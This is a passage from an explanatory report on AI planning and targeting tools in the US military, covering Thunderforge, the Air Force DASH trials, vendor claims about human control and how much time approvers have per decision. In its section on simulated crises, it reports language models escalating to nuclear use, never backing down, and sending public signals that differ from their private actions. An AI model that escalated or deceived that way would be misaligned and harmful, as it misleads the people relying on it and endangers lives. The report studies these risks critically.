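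The unit had asked companies for proposals in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative* reports that the unit wanted software to draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action against an adversary's likely responses, and compare the advantages and risks of each course. Staff had to be able to review and change the drafts easily.

Scale has since played down the drafting. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says that language models already complete planning paperwork with ease, and that Thunderforge is for work that takes more judgement, such as developing courses of action. Indo-Pacific Command had a language model before Thunderforge. Defense One reported that its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said in February 2025 that his headquarters was already using one. Reports that the command plans with AI may therefore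 not refer to Thunderforge.

### From a draft plan to a revised one

Planners use the system through a chat-like interface, where they can ask questions about a plan in ordinary English. The interface connects to a layer of agents, which connects to the simulators.

Several agents first examine the planner's draft. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a partial repost of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes agents that critique a plan across military domains, run analyses in parallel and flag weaknesses that people have overlooked. Scale's Dan Tadross compares each agent to a digital staff officer. A joint headquarters divides its staff into numbered directorates, including J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations and J4 for logistics. A J4 agent might check whether fuel would arrive in time, and a J2 agent might check whether the enemy would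 notice the move. It is unclear whether Scale has built an agent for each directorate.

The agents then send parts of the plan to a simulator. SAFE-SiM, one of the first simulators Scale chose, comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and models missions from the seafloor to space faster than real time. Operations research analysts currently load the data into such models and interpret the output, which can take days. In Scale's design, an agent writes the request to the simulator and summarizes the result, so a planner can start a run without an analyst.

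Other agents can change some of the inputs and start further runs. At the end, the planner receives revised courses of action with estimates of how likely each is to succeed, and can choose one, reject them all or ask for changes. Tadross says this moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop", by which he means judging the options the agents generate instead of managing each step.

The simulator matters because a language model can write a fluent plan that is physically impossible. Bryce Goodman, a contractor who leads the project for the Defense Innovation Unit, told IEEE Spectrum that a model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator with a map would reject that route, but it would not detect an input that is wrong yet physically possible.

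### Moving fighters, fuel and air defences

Suppose a Pacific command fears a missile attack on its main air base. A planner drafts a course of action that moves all 24 fighters and one of the base's two air-defence batteries to a small island airfield. Each fighter will fly twice a day, for a total of 48 flights a day. Each flight burns 10,000 litres of fuel, and a tanker ship brings the island 2.4 million litres per trip.

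A storm damaged the pier last month, so unloading the ship now takes four days, but the port's record still lists one. The logistics agent uses the record. Loading and sailing take three days per round trip, so it calculates that the ship can come every four days and deliver 600,000 litres a day, enough for 60 flights. It reports that the island will have plenty of fuel. With the damaged pier, the ship can come only every seven days, which gives about 343,000 litres a day, or 34 flights.

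The other agents build on the logistics agent's answer. The operations agent schedules all 48 flights. The air-defence agent supports moving the battery, because such a busy airfield needs protection. The simulator then compares the draft with an alternative that leaves half the fighters at the main base. Those aircraft have farther to fly, so the alternative produces only 40 flights a day.

The simulator varies the weather and the accuracy of the enemy's missiles across 1,000 runs, but keeps the unloading time fixed at one day. The draft does better than the alternative in nearly all of them. A planner could easily take this as strong evidence, although no run tested the pier. With the correct unloading time, the alternative is better, by 40 flights to 34. A command that followed the draft would have more fighters on the island than it could fuel, and only one battery defending its main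 base.

Adding more agents would not necessarily expose the error. Scale says its agents use a range of language models, which may help if one model reasons badly, but every model that reads the port's record will get the same wrong number. The human reviewers of the Minab target had a similar problem because they kept returning to one outdated file.

A planner could ask for the source and date of each assumption, and would then see that the port's record is older than the storm. The planner could also ask how much each number would have to change to reverse the ranking. If unloading took three days instead of one, the two plans would produce the same number of flights, so it is worth calling the port to check the unloading time.

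Agents could make this kind of check much easier. Lieutenant General David Harris, who led the Air Force's office for future planning, said in 2024 that AI could allow thousands of iterations in a war game that otherwise gives players three turns, according to DefenseScoop. If one of Thunderforge's agents varied the unloading time in its follow-up runs, the planner would see how much the results depended on it. But a person or an agent has to choose to vary it.

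Removing the specialist from each run also removes a chance to catch bad inputs, because an analyst who types in the unloading time may ask where it came from. But Scale AI says that rigorous modelling is often the first thing staffs drop when a crisis leaves them short of time. If that is right, planners in a crisis would often have to choose between an agent's simulation and none, and even a simulation with a bad input might reveal other problems.

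### What existed by late 2026

In May 2025, Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, said the command was about to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that he spoke on the sidelines of a Scale conference. IEEE Spectrum later reported that the command had tested some Thunderforge functions in a tabletop exercise in June, probably the same event. Neither account gives results, such as how many of the agents' criticisms the staff accepted.

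European Command's role is even less clear. When the unit announced the contract, the command's chief of staff, General Peter Andrysiak, called Thunderforge "a next step" in the command's use of data, according to Perez's report for the technology news site MeriTalk. In January 2026, Scale wrote that testing was under way at both commands but did not describe any test in Europe.

Scale's own publications from that month show how much of the design was still a plan:

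| Function | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing courses of action with a language model | Stephenson, May 2025 | In use at Indo-Pacific Command, by his account |
| Agents that critique a plan | IEEE Spectrum, 2025 | "Some" functions tested in one exercise |
| Agents that run SAFE-SiM | Scale, January 2026 | Among the first simulators for integration; no results published |
| Thousands of simulations overnight | Tadross and Jonker, January 2026 | Described in the future tense |
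| Plans that update from live sensor data | Scale, January 2026 | "Not yet a capability" |

In the blog post *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, two Scale executives, Tadross and Jonker (2026), write that agents "will be designed to" run the overnight simulations. By July the company sounded more confident. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper for European governments, refers to agent systems "already working in U.S. combatant commands", but also calls them pilots. Both descriptions can be true, since a system can work in a trial before a command relies on it for its plans.

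*Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary dated October 6, contains the only published performance figure, relayed from a Breaking Defense item about a Scale eBook. According to the summary, planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster in independent tests, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The control groups make this better evidence than a demonstration, but the summary identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization" and doesn't specify the number of teams, how the testers judged quality, or whether the teams used Thunderforge itself.

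Scale AI's advertising overstates the claim. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the eBook, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%", but mission analysis, in which staff work out what a task requires before they develop courses of action, is only one of the seven steps of joint planning. If mission analysis took 10 days of a 100-day process, cutting its time by 36 percent would save less than four days. The larger savings would have to come from the simulations. *Media Monitor* says that agents can build a scenario in hours instead of weeks, but cites no test to support this.

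Thunderforge also does not appear to have led to a production contract. Under the 2024 solicitation, a successful prototype could lead to one, possibly much larger than the original award, and the unit planned to extend the system to other combatant commands if it met expectations. Neither the unit nor Scale seems to have announced a production contract, and the October 6 summary still describes Thunderforge as the unit's program. The $500 million agreement of May 2026 is with a different office, and *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026) mentions Thunderforge separately. Since that agreement covers any Scale product, a command might use it to buy planning agents without a Thunderforge production contract.

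It is also unclear what Thunderforge would have to do to meet expectations. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Defense Innovation Unit had set no performance goals or metrics for its overall strategy. That finding does not concern Thunderforge specifically, and the unit may have private targets for the project. Without published targets, outsiders could not tell whether an expansion was due to good results or to enthusiasm for AI.

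### The Agent Network

In January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy memo to expand the Pentagon's use of AI and remove what he called bureaucratic obstacles. The strategy's Agent Network project takes the idea of planning agents much closer to combat. According to AI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website, the project covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

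On the five-step scale, that range could run from a theater-level course of action, months before any strike, to passing on an approved order. The wording is broad, however, because the "kill chain" in Air Force doctrine includes detection as well as engagement. An agent that summarized sensor reports would fit the description, and so would one that transmitted coordinates. The website also refers to "development and experimentation", which is not evidence that agents already carry out any part of a strike.

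A separate project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. Thunderforge combines both subjects, but neither project's description mentions it, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has made it part of either.

The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* suggests that once a commander has chosen a course of action, agents could help issue the orders to carry it out, saving hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle. In the island example, agents could draft the ship's schedule, the battery's movement order and the fighters' flight plans within minutes, but all three would contain the same mistake about the pier.

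### How much distance from strikes protects

People have more chances to correct a language model's errors in a campaign plan than in most of Maven's work, because further targeting steps come between the plan and a strike. Plans also change, and Scale itself argues that large parts of a standing plan can become irrelevant as soon as an enemy attacks. An error in a section that nobody uses will do no harm.

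But a plan affects the choices people have later. If the command in the example runs short of fuel for its fighters, it may have to use long-range missiles against targets it had meant to attack with aircraft. A pilot who sees a bus outside a building can sometimes call off the attack, while a missile crew hundreds of kilometres away usually can't see the building. The officer who chooses the missile may be making the best decision available, without knowing that aircraft were ruled out by an error in a fuel calculation months earlier.

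An error in how a plan ranks targets could be especially hard to trace. The Revolutionary Guard's navy, for example, was high on Central Command's list before the Minab strike. There is no evidence that a language model set that priority. If one had, its contribution would have been far removed from the strike on the school and hard to find in the target's file. The Brennan Center warns that AI errors can cascade until forces misidentify civilians as targets and overlook real threats. A mistaken priority could contribute to both by sending analysts to search the wrong kind of site.

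The protection the distance gives depends mostly on whether people use the time. According to Scale AI, a theater plan can take up to two years, and Thunderforge should let staff validate courses of action in hours or days instead of weeks or months. During those weeks, a logistics officer can also visit the port, or a colleague from another directorate can object.

Some advocates of agents would also cut staff. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for smaller, AI-enabled staffs because large headquarters are slow and vulnerable to attack. A missile strike on a headquarters could kill hundreds of planners, but a smaller staff would have fewer people who happened to know about a damaged pier. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) also favours using agents, but it warns that untrained users tend to let models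 replace critical thinking and calls for stress tests of staffs that work with agents. One such test would be to plant a false port record in an exercise and count how many planners found it before the fighters moved.

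## Tests of AI-generated plans and of the people who review them

Few public experiments have examined whether military software gives sound advice or whether staff notice unsound advice. The most relevant come from the US Air Force, which since 2025 has had software and military crews solve the same kinds of simulated battle problems. Two of its trials used tools from Maven. The others used software that companies wrote for those trials, and the Air Force asked reporters not to name the companies. Palantir or Scale AI may have taken part, but outsiders can't link any result to either company's product.

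### The DASH experiments

The series is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, several companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. They write software alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force divides command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each 2025 round covered one. Most of the figures come from officers quoted by Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the wing that hosts the tests.

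| Round | Task for the software | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Propose actions to take towards a unit or object | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds; people wrote 3 in about 16 minutes | Errors on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under 1 minute; people took about 19 | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
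| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | No figure published | No figure published |

It is unclear how many of the tools used language models. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the software in the first round as AI agents meant to act like a staff officer, not a commander. But in the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is more typical of a conventional algorithm working through combinations of aircraft and weapons. The results are therefore evidence about AI planning aids in general, but only weak evidence about Claude or GPT.

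Five teams took part in the first round. Their software had to work out which actions, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying a unit, were possible, permissible and desirable in a given case. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario without the software, then a similar one with it. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

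This order favours the software, because by the second scenario the crews had practised and had spent days advising the programmers. A control group that ran both scenarios without software would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The best-known criticism of the tools comes from the second round, in which seven teams wrote software to choose weapons for a target that someone had already identified (step 4 of the scale). In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". The third round had just begun, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* both make clear that he was talking about the second.

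The general added that some of the plans needed only a small change, which is milder than calling them unusable. In one example he gave, software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds, which can hide the target from the sensor. Breaking Defense notes that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the necessary checks.

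In the official report on the same round, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley sounds more positive, writing that the software's accuracy was on par with people's. Both accounts can be true if people made similar mistakes. But the software wrote ten plans in the general's comparison and people wrote three, so at the same error rate the software would produce more than three times as many bad plans.

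The 6,000 solutions covered roughly 20 problems, or about 300 for each. One company's tool produced valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, which would leave about 90 invalid options in a set of 300. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said a single fix would have raised the rate above 90 percent. The software ranked the options so that battle managers could start at the top instead of reading all 300. The success rate among the top few would therefore matter more than the overall rate, but the Air Force has not published it.

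Estimates of the time saved also vary widely. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster, and an airman there said the task took about ten minutes without it. Ohlund's figure may include the time people spent reading the options, which would make it more useful, because a commander has to wait for that too. If a battle manager needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write three themselves.

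### The 97 percent result

In the third round, seven teams wrote software to generate full courses of action, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kind of problem without it. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans the personnel wrote. The report does not give the number of plans, the scores of the other six tools or the method for judging viability.

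Comparing the best of seven tools with typical human performance favors the software. A headquarters choosing a product would need to know how an average tool performed and whether the best one would also do best on new problems.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained much of the gap. The organizers deliberately gave the crews an hour of unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and one was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to learn about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand and, unlike the software, often forgot or misremembered details under pressure.

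The winning company had also prepared its data unusually well. Its staff put everything into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so the software could use it. This probably helps explain why the Air Force team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). At a real headquarters, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

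The test's simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers announced events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days, a weakness found in the second round.

Even so, the result shows that software with good data can produce workable plans for problems that people without specialist training struggle with. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said some of the output was "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

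### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three earlier tasks in an experiment called MASH. One company's tool proposed actions, a second matched weapons to those actions, and a third built a course of action around each match. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the software that passed data between the tools.

In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six. He called the tool's options accurate, but the Air Force has published no measurement. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends showed a significant gain in speed.

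Accuracy matters more when tools work in sequence. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 percent of the time. The final plan may look complete even if the first tool misidentified an object as an enemy. A battle manager who checks only the last step, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel, would not catch that error.

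Another DASH round followed in July, a date taken from a photo caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley describes a more demanding scenario in which the rules of engagement changed while crews were working. Software from the laboratory measured each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force should have detailed results, but its report doesn't include them.

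### Language models as heads of state

Researchers have also put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. These studies test which actions a model takes when it has power, whereas the DASH rounds tested whether a plan would work. None of the studies used any of the four platforms.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three commercial models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, about 16 each. The scenarios included disputes over resources, fears of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival.

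In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, so it could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options that ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear launch. They saw only descriptions of the options, without numbers ranking their severity.

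Payne found that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use, although full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never accommodated the opponent or withdrew. Some of the escalation came from the simulation itself, which occasionally replaced a model's action with a more severe one to represent an accident.

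Deadlines changed the results. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. Three games in each condition are too few to estimate either model's strength reliably, but the results suggest that a test under one set of conditions may not reliably predict behaviour under another.

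Payne summarizes two earlier studies, both from 2024, that raised similar concerns about older models. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne criticizes such studies for usually relying on single decisions or simplified choices, which leave no room for reputation and learning. His longer games address this, but they do not include a group of human players. He argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

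A model playing a head of state does a very different job from one assisting a planner. In the game, the model has to act every turn against an opponent it is trying to beat, and its choices take effect without anyone's approval. Nothing real is at stake, and the model may treat the exercise as fiction. A planner's assistant answers a narrower question, such as how to disable a fuel depot by Friday, and the people who receive its answer can reject it. Payne's results therefore do not show that a model inside Maven would recommend nuclear weapons, or that a commander would accept the recommendation.

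Two of the findings could still matter for planning. If deadlines make a model more aggressive, a planner who mentions a Friday deadline may receive three courses of action that are all riskier than the model would have offered otherwise. A model that rarely backs down in a game may also not suggest waiting or withdrawing. The planner would still make the choice, but from a narrower set of options. Testers could check for the deadline effect by asking the same planning question with and without a deadline and comparing the answers.

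The games most resemble real use when planners have software play the enemy, as in the wargaming planned for Thunderforge. If a language model playing the adversary escalated more readily than the real government would, staff might reject a sound plan as too dangerous or prepare for an unlikely attack. This could happen even if the software that helped write the plan worked perfectly.

### Do reviewers catch bad advice?

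A more accurate tool can lead to more bad decisions if staff trust it more and check its plans less carefully. Suppose one tool produces 100 unsound plans in every 1,000, and wary staff catch 90 of them, so 10 get through. A better tool produces only 30, but staff trust it and catch just 5, so 25 get through.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on this kind of overtrust in a security setting, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm.

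People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. If the same pattern holds in a headquarters, a short introductory course could make some staff more likely to accept bad advice. This is a particular concern for Maven, which gained tens of thousands of users before formal training was available.

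But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Trained officers might be more careful, or more tired and hurried. Participants identifying aircraft could also look for the right answer in the picture, while an officer judging a course of action usually has no such simple check.

The DASH participants were military personnel, and their comments suggest some reasons checking may be difficult. DefenseScoop reports that in the second round the software often explained its rankings, which gave battle managers more confidence in their decisions. An explanation helps if it includes an assumption the reader can check, such as clear skies over the target, but it can do harm if it only makes a wrong choice sound reasonable.

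Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the exercise made him consider satellites and ships where he would normally have thought of aircraft, but that he lacked the training to make full use of them. The software was most useful to him for the options he knew least about, where he would also be least likely to spot an error.

Nguyen began the third round sceptical and said that seeing imperfect but useful plans increased her trust. That increase may be healthy if she continued to correct the remaining 20 percent. People can also trust software too little. In an older DARPA test mentioned by The War Zone, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

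None of the published DASH reports gives the number of bad plans that crews rejected or accepted. The Air Force may be able to work out these numbers, since its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and on how people and software worked together. To measure this properly, researchers would have to insert plans with known faults and compare crews using different tools and time limits. No such study of military staff using AIP, Maven, Donovan or Thunderforge appears to be public.

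### What is known from tests of Maven

The two Air Force trials that used Maven took place at the same centre as the DASH rounds. The first ran from June 4 to 13, 2025. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) describes an application developed under the Maven Smart System that made real-time recommendations to teams handling dynamic targets. The teams developed their own courses of action without relying on the application, so that observers could compare them with its recommendations.

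This is a good design because it shows what people would have done without seeing the software's suggestion. The organizers also reduced the number of problems to focus on accuracy. According to the public account, the differences showed the value of human intuition, experience and situational awareness. But a disagreement is evidence of good human judgement only if the human was right, and the account does not include how often people and the software disagreed or which was right.

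The second trial, Capstone 2025, was the last in the year's series. Over five days, crews used several Maven tools, including the Target Workbench board. The organizers kept the same scenario and targets each day but made the conditions more complex. Early on, operators noticed discrepancies in the targeting recommendations of a tool called Maverick. Henley reports in *Capstone 2025* that they changed the tool's priorities and its recommendations became more accurate.

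Here, at least, users caught bad advice from Maverick, which appears to be a Maven tool. They could correct it by changing priorities, which suggests that Maverick is a ranking algorithm rather than a language model. Without figures, outsiders can't tell how many errors the users missed. Repeating the scenario also made bad advice easier to spot, because by the third day the crew knew the targets and had a good idea of what a sensible recommendation looked like. Settings that work well for one set of targets may fail on another. A fresh scenario on the last day would have tested both the crew and the new settings.

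The Air Force ran both trials to improve its tools and tactics, not as independent tests of whether a product is good enough to use. It planned to give fuller reports to its own commands but does not appear to have published them. There is even less evidence for the other platforms, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them.

Independent evaluations could come from GAO or from the Pentagon's operational test office, which evaluates whether major systems work in the hands of ordinary military users. Neither appears to have published an assessment of how accurate Maven's recommendations are, how often its language models leave out or invent facts, or how many errors its users catch. Classified assessments may exist, and the results of the rigorous testing promised in Feinberg's memo could also remain classified.

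## How vendors and the Pentagon describe human control

Palantir, Scale AI and the Pentagon all give assurances about human judgement. The case that these platforms are safe rests largely on those assurances, because there is little public data on how often reviewers catch bad advice. Most of the assurances are probably true as worded, but they cover less than the phrase "human control" suggests.

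### What the companies say

Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a March 2026 Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today.

Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's UK and European business, gave the BBC a fuller account soon afterwards, in an interview republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. He called Maven a "support tool" and said a human always makes the ultimate decision, adding, "That's the current set-up." The BBC asked about commanders who were short of time and told their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. Mosley said that was a question for Palantir's military customers, who decide "who gets to make what decision".

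These two answers are hard to reconcile, because if customers decide who makes each decision, Palantir can't promise that a person always will. It can only describe how its present customers use the product, which may be why Mosley spoke of the "current" set-up. His colleague Polly Scully likewise told Janes that each military can choose how far to automate targeting.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, describes the product more aggressively. He told CNBC that Maven takes language models and "makes them actually lethal and useful in the battlefield", according to Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System*. This is consistent with the claim about lethal decisions, since a rangefinder also makes a gun more lethal without deciding when to fire. But Karp credited Maven with a large share of the result, while Mosley played down its influence.

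In his October interview with CBS News, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that if a company licenses an AI model that works as expected and then misuses it, the company is responsible. Asked why Palantir had not signed the White House accord in which AI developers pledged internal controls and an external auditor, he replied that the accord was for companies that make AI models, and that Palantir's business was deploying such models safely. Palantir, which connects those models to target lists, has therefore not promised the outside audits that the developers have.

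Sankar also rejected Bloomberg's account of the Minab strike, in which officials said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. He said human error was the likely cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Palantir had since built AI to double-check work "outside the process that we own", he said. The phrase suggests he considers the underlying target records the military's responsibility.

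The Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation for Thunderforge asked for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment", DefenseScoop reported. The unit also required that staff be able to review and change drafts easily, which is a more useful assurance because someone can test it. Scale's Dan Tadross openly describes less human involvement in the intermediate steps when he says planners will move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". That change is easier to defend for a campaign plan than for a strike due in ten minutes.

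Contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models replaced Claude, fall under Hegseth's "any lawful use" order. Toh and Ayoub quote the Pentagon as saying it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Any contract on those terms leaves human control to the law and the Pentagon's own policies. If these developers, like Anthropic, can't see what users type on classified networks, they also have no direct way to check how their models are used.

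### What the Pentagon says

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The same day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, announced a network of AI agents that would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". According to Banner and Backbone, the Pentagon renamed his office the Super Intelligence Office in November but said its mission had not changed.

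The official did not define "critical". Approving a strike must count as critical, but choosing which 50 of 5,000 sites an analyst examines first may not, even though that choice largely determines which sites anyone proposes. Similarly, software can recommend a target without selecting it "autonomously".

Bloomberg asked for the statement because it had obtained a new edition of the military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The document describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions". It forecasts a move towards systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the official was describing the present, but "always" then applies only as long as the current policy lasts.

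The new edition also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. But when the BBC asked who would be responsible if something went wrong, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

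Few outsiders can check this against the text because the Pentagon does not release the document, although it is unclassified. The only public edition dates from 2018. The Joint Staff attributed the changes to a multiyear process, and it is unclear whether the changes include lessons from Iran.

### Six questions about human control

"Human control" is easier to test as six questions. The table compares each organization's public claims, including those in manuals and doctrine. It does not show how any headquarters works in practice.

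| Question | Palantir | Scale AI and the Defense Innovation Unit | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve? | A human, chosen by the customer | Planners and commanders | Commanders and those to whom they delegate |
| What does the approver see? | Many sources on one screen, with no stated minimum | Drafts that staff can review | The most accurate picture "possible" |
| How long does the approver have? | Left to the customer | No minimum | No minimum |
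| Can the approver trace the source? | Partly: the manuals promise a trace of automated steps | Yes in Donovan, through citations; unclear for Thunderforge | Partly: doctrine requires a target folder |
| Is refusal practical? | Users can disapprove; pressure to approve is left to the customer | Staff can change or reject drafts | Commanders can reject targets; pressure is not addressed |
| What does the system log? | Every action by a person or an agent | Not addressed | Not addressed |

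An inspector could answer the first question by checking the permission settings, most importantly whether they let the same person propose a target and approve it.

It is harder to determine what the approver sees. One screen might show a label, coordinates and a rank, while another also shows the latest image, its date and two conflicting reports. In either case, an official could truthfully say that a human approved the strike.

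An inspector could test whether approvers can trace a target back to its source by picking 50 approved targets and asking an officer who had not worked on them to find the original evidence for each. If this took ten minutes per target and the approvers had only two, they would not have had time to use the links to the evidence.

An officer can always click "disapprove", but whether they do depends mostly on pressure. If a headquarters judges its staff by targets per day, every refusal lowers the figure, and the officer may also have to explain it to an impatient superior. It helps if the officer can send a doubtful target back for new imagery and review it again the next day, because they then don't have to choose between approving it and losing it. The share of targets that approvers reject is a useful sign, though a very low share could mean either that the earlier work was excellent or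 that the approvers had stopped checking.

An investigator could reconstruct a decision from a log only if the log recorded which documents the approver opened, how long they stayed open, and why the approver rejected other targets that day.

Palantir's claims are strongest on permissions and logs, which are features of its software, and weakest on time and pressure, which it leaves to the customer. That is partly fair, since a software company can't set a general's deadlines, and Mosley was right about policy when he said of the rules for decisions, "That's not our role." But Palantir designs the screen on which officers make those decisions, and its design choices affect both time and pressure. It could keep the approval button inactive until the officer had opened the latest image, or make returning a target for more work as quick as approving it.

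Headquarters could also set their own minimum standards. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

### How much time an approver has

If a headquarters approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one person working without a break would have 1.44 minutes per decision. Twenty people dividing the work would have 28.8 minutes per decision. The time per decision is the number of people on duty times the minutes available, divided by the number of decisions.

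The result depends heavily on how the headquarters organizes the work. If the 20 people split into two 12-hour shifts, only ten are on duty at once and the time falls to 14.4 minutes. If two officers must also read every file, it falls to 7.2 minutes. Adding junior staff does not help with targets that only a senior commander may approve. A general who must review 60 such targets in a 12-hour day has 12 minutes for each, assuming no other duties.

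US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but this formula can't be applied to that figure because it is a count of strikes, not approvals. When planners prepare strikes in advance, the strike rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on review. Suppose commanders had approved 900 of the targets over the previous 30 days and 100 on the day itself. A single approver working around the clock would have had 48 minutes for each of the earlier targets and 14.4 minutes for each of the later ones.

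If an officer spends 48 minutes reviewing a file and approves it a month before the strike, the information is a month old by the time of the attack, so someone still has to check the site again shortly beforehand. Staff reportedly had little time for such checks in the days before the war began.

The strike figures also vary by speaker. Sankar spoke of "2,000 strikes in 48 hours", according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, while Admiral Cooper reported nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours. If one person had made every approval during the strikes, they would have had an average of 1.44 minutes per strike by Sankar's figures, or about three minutes per target by Cooper's.

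Sankar claims that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the 50 people would have worked 4,000 hours, or four hours per strike. The one person would have 14.4 seconds per strike, including any time for review.

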